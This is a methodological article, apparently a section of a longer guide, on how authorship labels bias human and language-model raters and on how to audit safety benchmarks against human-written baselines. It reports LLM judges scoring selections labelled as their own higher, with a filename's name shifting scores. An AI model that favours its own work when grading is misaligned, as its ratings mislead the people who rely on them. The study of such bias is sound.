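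The Bradley-Terry model leads to the same conclusion. Swapping the labels multiplied people's odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 1.75. Half the natural logarithm of 1.75 is 0.28, which is the penalty for an AI label relative to a human one. The penalty in the Ethicist experiment was 0.32. For the language models it is 0.72, more than twice either human figure.

The human label named Queneau, so some of the effect could come from respect for a famous writer. The researchers repeated the experiment on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", then with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and got similar results both times. They did not run either version with people, so Queneau's reputation may account for more of the 13.7-point effect in people than of the effect in models.

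### Bad reasoning under a human label

*Label Over Logic?* supports the opposite conclusion. In that study, 505 people and three language models rated the logic of comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a custom must be right because it is old.

People rated sound comments about the same under every label. They gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when these were labeled as written by a human, 3.37 when labeled as written by "a human with AI assistance," 2.53 when labeled as written by an AI, and 2.40 when unlabeled. Participants who saw either of the first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, which fits the idea that they read less critically.

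The gap of 0.82 points between the human and AI labels is larger than most label effects on advice or fiction, and the experiment is worth repeating before relying on its size. The human label made people more lenient towards bad arguments, but they were already critical of unlabelled comments, so removing an AI label would have changed the ratings of bad arguments by only 0.13 points.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label, but their ratings distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones less clearly than those of people who saw no labels. These people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and only 0.7 for each of the other two models.

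### "Your own" work and other models' work

Automated graders, unlike human raters, may be grading their own output. Earlier research often found that models rate their own writing more highly, but it was unclear whether they were biased or had written better answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own story choices when they haven't written the text themselves. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. They did this 30 times, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Without source labels, the models did not generally favor their own selections after the researchers adjusted for each selection's quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges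 whose scores barely varied.

The preference returned when the selections were labeled. The team took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own, while its actual source had no measurable effect. Most judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 only lowered the latter.

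The team repeated the test on 90 research proposals after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A grader can thus favor a source on one question and penalize it on another, as human raters may when they judge blame and permission.

Hiding the label worked in this experiment partly because the selections contained none of the models' own prose. Even so, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges apparently didn't use that information, but the result shows that a lot of identifying information can remain after a team removes every trace of style.

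### A name in a filename

A label can reach an automated grader by accident. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of Popov's own documents on a scale of 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_ChatGPT.md" or "Document_from_Sergey.md".

An AI's name in the filename lowered the score by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude, compared with the average for the plain filename and the one with Sergey's name. Popov's estimates imply that Claude scored AI names and Sergey's name almost identically and the file with no name about 0.25 points lower, so its result doesn't show a preference for AI authors over Sergey. Hiding the author from Claude would therefore have lowered the score. In *Label Over Logic?*, people were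 also at least as hard on unlabelled fallacies as on those attributed to AI. A team that removes labels therefore has to remove them from everything it compares.

Popov then had the three models write 90 texts and score them. All three now scored files with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name. For GPT and Gemini, most of the variation due to labels was the same from text to text. For Claude, more than four fifths of it depended on the text, so applying the same correction to every score would not work.

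The 90 texts also show the limits of hiding names. Under the plain filename, GPT scored its own texts 0.34 points higher than its strictness and the quality of its writing would predict, Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher, and Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Chae and colleagues found no such preference when the models judged lists of ready-made sentences, so the judges may have been responding to the style of the prose. Popov suggests scrambling a file's metadata, but notes that favourite phrases, rhythm and invisible watermarks are harder to remove. Watermarks could become a bigger problem now that EU law requires AI providers to mark their output in machine-readable form.

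### Why the results differ

| Study | Labels compared | The grader's task | Effect on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The human-authorship halo* | Human or AI | Choose one of two passages | 34.3 percentage points |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Human, AI, mixed or none | Score one comment, 1 to 5 | No reliable difference |
| Chae and colleagues | Own or another model's | Score one selection, 1 to 7 | 0.43 points |
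| Popov, AI-written texts | A person's or an AI's name | Score one text, 0 to 10 | 0.11 to 0.13 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the effect. A forced choice can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in percentages, especially for a grader that gives nearly the same score every time. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored one of Popov's documents repeatedly under one filename, the scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. If it scored two equally good texts separately and chose the one with the higher score, a 0.11-point penalty for an AI label would make the labelled text lose about 70% of the time. The models in the literary study rejected correctly labelled AI passages 70.2% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, since those were different models reading different texts, but effects of 0.11 points and 34.3 percentage points may be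 closer in size than they look.

The literary study also showed the grader both labels at once. Placing "human" beside "AI" may lead a model to treat authorship as relevant to the choice. In *Label Over Logic?*, each model judged one comment at a time, with no second label for comparison.

Another possibility is that graders rely on labels only when a question is a matter of taste. One of Queneau's exercises is evidence against a simple version of this. The exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Models chose the faulty text 28.9% of the time with true labels and 63.9% with swapped ones, while people chose it less often when it carried the human label. But language models are notoriously bad at counting letters, and they may rely on the label whenever they can't check the answer themselves. This doesn't explain why people, who could spot the fallacies well enough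 without a label, became so lenient when they saw a human label.

The models also differ. The judges in the literary study date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest effect came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old. Human and AI labels may affect newer models less, although the label "your own" still clearly affected the 2026 models that Chae and colleagues tested. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one set of current models the literary passages one at a time and the fallacious comments in pairs.

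None of these studies had a model rate how harmful a response was, so they can't show whether an automated grader would score the bulldog insult differently under a person's name. A team could easily test its own grader by swapping the source labels, since a machine needs no debriefing and the scoring is cheap (Popov collected 25,920 scores for less than $50).

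## Calibrating ratings against human-written responses

Even with perfect blinding, a severity score is hard to interpret by itself. If raters give a chatbot's responses an average of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, that could mean the chatbot is dangerous, the prompts are difficult or the raters are strict. A human-written baseline helps to separate these explanations. People answer the same prompts, and the same raters score their answers in the same way. The chatbot is doing badly if the people average 1, but rather well if they average 3.

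Published scores for AI responses often lack a comparison with human-written ones. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), a clinical psychologist rated 100 AI answers and gave them an average of 1.14 out of 5 for potential harmfulness. The sample contained only AI answers, and the psychologist might have given a careful colleague's answers 1.0 or 1.5, so we can't tell from this score whether the AI answers were more or less harmful than a human's.

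Raters may judge answers more gently when they know people wrote them. A baseline of human-written responses doesn't remove this label effect, so a team also has to control what it tells raters about the source.

### Whose answers to compare with

The meaning of a comparison with human-written responses depends on who wrote them. Aharoni and colleagues used the best answers from an introductory philosophy class, Festor and colleagues used advice from ordinary participants, and Meincke and colleagues used a newspaper's ethicist. The same chatbot could easily be rated above the students and below the ethicist. For the man with chest pain, realistic alternatives to a chatbot include a doctor, a neighbour and no advice at all.

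In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared the harm that language models' medical advice could cause with the harm of doing nothing, using 100 cases in which a doctor had sought a specialist's advice. Following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. A rater who scores only the words in a response would probably give a refusal a 0 for severity, even though a refusal that never mentions a heart attack leaves someone with heart attack symptoms in danger.

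The team also had 101 physicians write plans for the same cases, some with AI help. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, rather than whole plans, and software then checked which actions each plan included. The listed actions had no author, so beliefs about who wrote a plan could not affect the harm ratings. This avoids the problem for medical advice, but it wouldn't work for insults, where the harm lies in the wording.

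*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a safety benchmark with a human-written baseline. It uses 100 questions from a public counselling forum, each with the most upvoted therapist answer and answers from three language models. Five mental health professionals rated every answer without being told that some came from AI.

| Who wrote the answers | Toxicity (1 to 5) | Flagged for medical advice |
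|---|---|---|
| Therapists on the forum | 2.56 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.64 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.36 | 14% |

Raters flagged 14% of Llama's responses and 17% of the therapists' for giving advice that only licensed professionals should give. The therapists' higher rate doesn't show that Llama's rate is safe, because the forum's therapists were licensed and could legitimately give advice that could be a breach coming from Llama.

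The toxicity scores don't show that therapists are more harmful than chatbots, either. "Toxicity" here included dismissive or stigmatising language. The therapists were writing informal forum posts, while the researchers had told the models to act as professional therapists who could reply only once. A fairer baseline would give therapists the same instructions and pay them for their time.

For a second test, the team had clinicians write 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures, and this time only models answered. GPT-5 recommended a specific medication in 47% of its responses to the questions meant to provoke that failure. Without therapists' answers, it is unclear how often therapists would have made the same mistake.

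The human answers must also be in people's own words. The *CounselBench* therapists wrote before 2022, so ChatGPT could not have helped them. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three experts with psychiatric training rate one human and nine AI responses to each of 1,000 conversations. The ratings were blind and covered safety. But some of the human responses came from a collection of counselling sessions that its creators had standardised with ChatGPT, which makes the comparison between human and AI responses less clear.

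### Selection and length

Picking the best human answers can change a baseline as much as changing the writers. Suppose people's answers have an average severity of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1. If a team collects five answers to each prompt and keeps only the least severe, the average falls to about 0.8. A chatbot that scores 1.5 on its first attempt then looks dangerous, although its answers are less severe than the average person's. Human and chatbot answers should therefore be selected by the same rule.

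A longer response has more chances to be rated unsafe because, under the MLCommons guidelines, a response is unsafe if any part of it is unsafe. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a five-sentence response fails 4.9% of the time and a 20-sentence response fails 18.2% of the time.

Li, Yao and colleagues capped the AI answers at 250 words and regenerated any that ran over. This makes the comparison fairer, but raters then judge shorter answers than the chatbot would normally give. A team could score AI responses at their natural length, which is what users receive, and also score a set written to the same limit as the human answers, to see how much of the gap comes from length.

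### The audit, step by step

A team can separate the quality of the responses from the effect of the label by showing raters both AI and human responses under an AI label, under a human label and with no label.

1. Draw the prompts from the team's own benchmark, and sort them by type of harm, such as insults, dangerous advice and false claims.
2. Collect AI and human responses with the same instructions, length limit and selection rule.
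3. Set aside responses that give away their author, such as those that begin "As an AI", because nobody will believe them under a human label. Analyse claims like "I lost my father too" separately.
4. Assign each rater at random to one label for the whole session, and repeat the label on every page. Each rater sees both AI and human responses.
5. Ask one question in fixed wording, for example how much harm the response could do to someone who believed it.
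6. After the last rating, ask raters who they think wrote the responses, and then what the label was.
7. Tell raters afterwards which labels were false, and correct any dangerous advice.

The team should settle its analysis plan, including which differences it will test, before the first rating. The question in step 5 matters because label effects can differ between questions about the same text. In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues found that an AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5 but had no significant effect on ratings of cognitive empathy (whether the author seemed to detect the other person's feelings).

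### Reading the six averages

The audit produces six averages. These are invented severity scores from 0 to 4, where higher is worse.

| Who wrote the responses | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| People | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses, AI label against human label | 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4 | The label effect on AI responses |
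| Human responses, AI label against human label | 2.2 − 2.0 = +0.2 | The label effect on human responses |
| The first label effect against the second | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 | Whether the label matters more for AI responses |
| AI responses, AI label against no label | 1.8 − 1.7 = +0.1 | The effect of disclosure |
| No label, AI responses against human ones | 1.7 − 2.1 = −0.4 | The difference in the texts, judged blind |
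| True labels, AI responses against human ones | 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 | The text and the label together |

A team that used only true labels would report that the chatbot's responses were 0.2 points safer than people's. When both carry the same label, the chatbot's responses are rated 0.4 or 0.6 points safer, depending on the label, for an average of 0.5. The AI label makes responses seem 0.3 points less safe on average, which hides more than half of the chatbot's advantage.

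Festor and colleagues' first experiment used this design, with ratings of satisfaction instead of severity. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label, while the human advice scored 3.64 and 3.52. The AI label lowered scores by 0.22 for GPT-4's advice and 0.12 for the human advice, but the two drops did not differ significantly.

Raters' answers to the final question about authorship help show how strong the test was. In the invented audit, 90% of raters who see the AI label might believe that an AI wrote the responses, along with 40% of those who see the human label. The labels would then have changed the beliefs of only half the raters, so an average label effect of 0.3 suggests that a full change of belief would shift scores by 0.6. This holds only if the label affects scores entirely through that belief, and if raters' opinions of the responses didn't influence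 who they said wrote them.

### Without false labels

A team that doesn't want to deceive its raters can keep only the four cells with a true label or no label. In the invented example, the team would find that disclosure raises the AI's severity by 0.1 and lowers people's by 0.1, but it would not find the 1.4. Detecting a difference of 0.1 also takes 16 times as many ratings as detecting one of 0.4, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

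Raters can also score the responses unlabelled, then learn the true source and score them again. Nakano and colleagues used this order, although their disclosures were simulated. Comparing each rater's two sets of scores removes differences in strictness between raters. But raters can see what the team is testing, and they may change their scores to please the team or keep them the same to look consistent. A control group that scores everything twice without learning the source would show how much scores change without disclosure.

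### How many ratings

To detect a difference between two percentages with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of judgments needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the change from 46.8% to 53.7% in The Ethicist experiment, this gives about 820, assuming the judgments are independent. In practice, that means a different rater for each one. Several judgments from one rater provide less information than the same number from different raters, because a strict rater is strict every time. To account for this, the total has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the share of variation that comes from differences between raters.

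In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, that share was about 29% for satisfaction. With five judgments per rater, the 820 judgments needed in each condition rise to about 1,770, from 354 raters. With 20 per rater, they rise to about 5,340, from 267 raters. Tripling the number of judgments reduces the number of raters needed by only a quarter, so recruiting more raters is usually better than asking each one for more judgments. The 29% figure is based on scores and may be too high for choices between two responses, where a rater's general strictness matters less.

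The same approach works for severity scores. If their standard deviation is 1, detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 390 independent ratings per condition, or roughly 850 if 170 raters give five each.

The precision of the comparison between AI and human responses also depends on the number of texts. About 19% of the variation in Festor and colleagues' satisfaction ratings came from differences between texts. With 50 texts from each source, chance differences in which texts are chosen create a margin of error of about 0.2 points out of 5 in the gap between the AI and human averages. With ten from each, the margin is about 0.4, and adding raters does not reduce it. Differences in quality between texts have little influence on the estimated effect of the label, because the same texts appear under every label.

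### Anchor items and differential item functioning

An average label effect can hide responses whose ratings the label changes in unusual ways. Researchers who design tests and questionnaires call a related problem differential item functioning (DIF). In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) say an item shows DIF when people at the same level of whatever the test measures respond to it differently depending on their group. The groups can be experimental conditions. In an audit, each response is an item, the label determines the group, and the level is how strictly a rater scores in general.

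Differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform if the gap between groups is the same at every level of the trait being measured, and non-uniform if it varies, for example because the label sways lenient raters more than strict ones. Checking whether individual raters are consistent will not reveal DIF. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" consistently answers a different question from the one intended. A rater who always treats severity as blame has the same problem.

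Matching raters on strictness, however, hides any effect the AI label has on all responses equally. If the label adds 0.3 to every response, raters who see it look 0.3 stricter, and no response shows DIF once they are matched. The method finds only responses that the label affects more or less than the others.

Well-chosen anchor items solve this problem. An anchor is an item that researchers assume works the same way in both groups, which lets them put the groups on a common scale. Wallin and Huang give an example in which the true differences between two groups on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the same answers imply differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and one group appears to be 0.8 higher overall. Both versions fit the data equally well. Similarly, if the AI label raised severity ratings for medical advice, a team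 that used medical advice as the anchor could wrongly conclude that the label made insults seem milder.

The safest anchors for an audit are responses that every rater scores before seeing any label, because a label cannot affect a score already given. Anchors are most useful when a team compares groups it did not randomise, such as this year's raters and last year's, because random assignment already makes groups equally strict on average.

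Researchers can also pick anchors from the data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gave AI models maths problems in several languages, used the 63 problems whose difficulty ranking varied least as anchors, and tested the other 187 against them. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of those 187 problems worked differently than in English. But if an AI label shifts the ratings of every response, even the responses that shift least are not unaffected anchors.

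Giving raters examples for the ends of the scale is a weaker form of anchoring. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues used a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children across borders for 100. This gives everyone the same extremes, but raters can still disagree about what deserves a 50.

The many-facet Rasch model can estimate how severe each text is and how strict each rater is on a single scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes this model and argues that when ratings fit it badly, researchers should treat the poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, not as a reason to adjust the model. If a response fits well under a human label and badly under an AI label, the team should reread the response before correcting anything.

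### When to correct the scores

After an audit, a team can subtract the label effect from every AI score to estimate how raters would judge the responses if they thought a person had written them. In the invented example, the chatbot's 1.8 would become 1.4, its average under a human label. Neither number can be taken as the true severity, because raters may be too hard on machines or too easy on people, and the audit measures only the difference. The team therefore has to decide whether it wants the responses scored as a person's work.

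A correction makes sense when authorship shouldn't affect the answer, the effect is similar across types of content, and the team measured it precisely with the same question and similar raters. The team should report both the corrected and uncorrected ratings when raters might have a good reason to care about the author, as when a response includes "I lost my father too", or when the estimate is uncertain. A correction also adds error. If the benchmark average has a margin of error of 0.10 and the label effect has a margin of 0.20, the corrected average has a margin of about 0.22.

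Adjusting the average rating doesn't correct the failure rate. For example, if raters give whole numbers and any rating above 2.5 counts as a failure, subtracting 0.4 turns a 3 into 2.6, which is still a failure. The team would have to compare the share of failures under each label directly.

A single correction is also inaccurate when the label effect depends on content. If an AI label lowers ratings of insults by 0.2 and raises ratings of medical advice by 0.2, and 80% of the audited responses are insults, the average effect is −0.12. Adding 0.12 to every score leaves the insult ratings 0.08 too low and moves the medical advice ratings from 0.20 too high to 0.32 too high. The overall average would be right only for a benchmark with the same mixture. Separate corrections for each type of harm would be better, if the team has enough ratings to estimate them.

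### What to disclose about the baseline

Readers can't judge a comparison with people unless they know who the people were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI system has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Although it wasn't written for severity ratings, its requirements for human baselines are a useful model and carry over fairly easily, with some additions.

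| What STREAM asks for | What a team should add for written responses |
|---|---|
| The number of people, their qualifications and how the team recruited them | Whether the writers could use AI, and how the team selected their answers |
| Their scores, with the uncertainty, and any differences from the AI's test | The instructions and length limits on each side, and the labels that raters saw |
| The time, resources and incentives they had | Whether the writers knew that raters would score their answers for harm |

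Careless human participants bias the comparison with AI in opposite directions on capability tests and severity benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time or motivation will do badly on a capability test, which makes the AI look more dangerous by comparison. On a severity benchmark, careless writers produce worse advice, which makes the AI look safer.

Some prompts rule out a human baseline. For example, a team shouldn't ask people to write convincing instructions for a poison. In such cases, STREAM asks developers to explain why they have no baseline and give another point of reference, such as a threshold set by experts or a more capable model's score. McCaslin and colleagues caution that comparing models only with one another can hide a worrying absolute level. If every chatbot on a benchmark gives dangerous advice about chest pain, the one that does so least often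 will still rank first.
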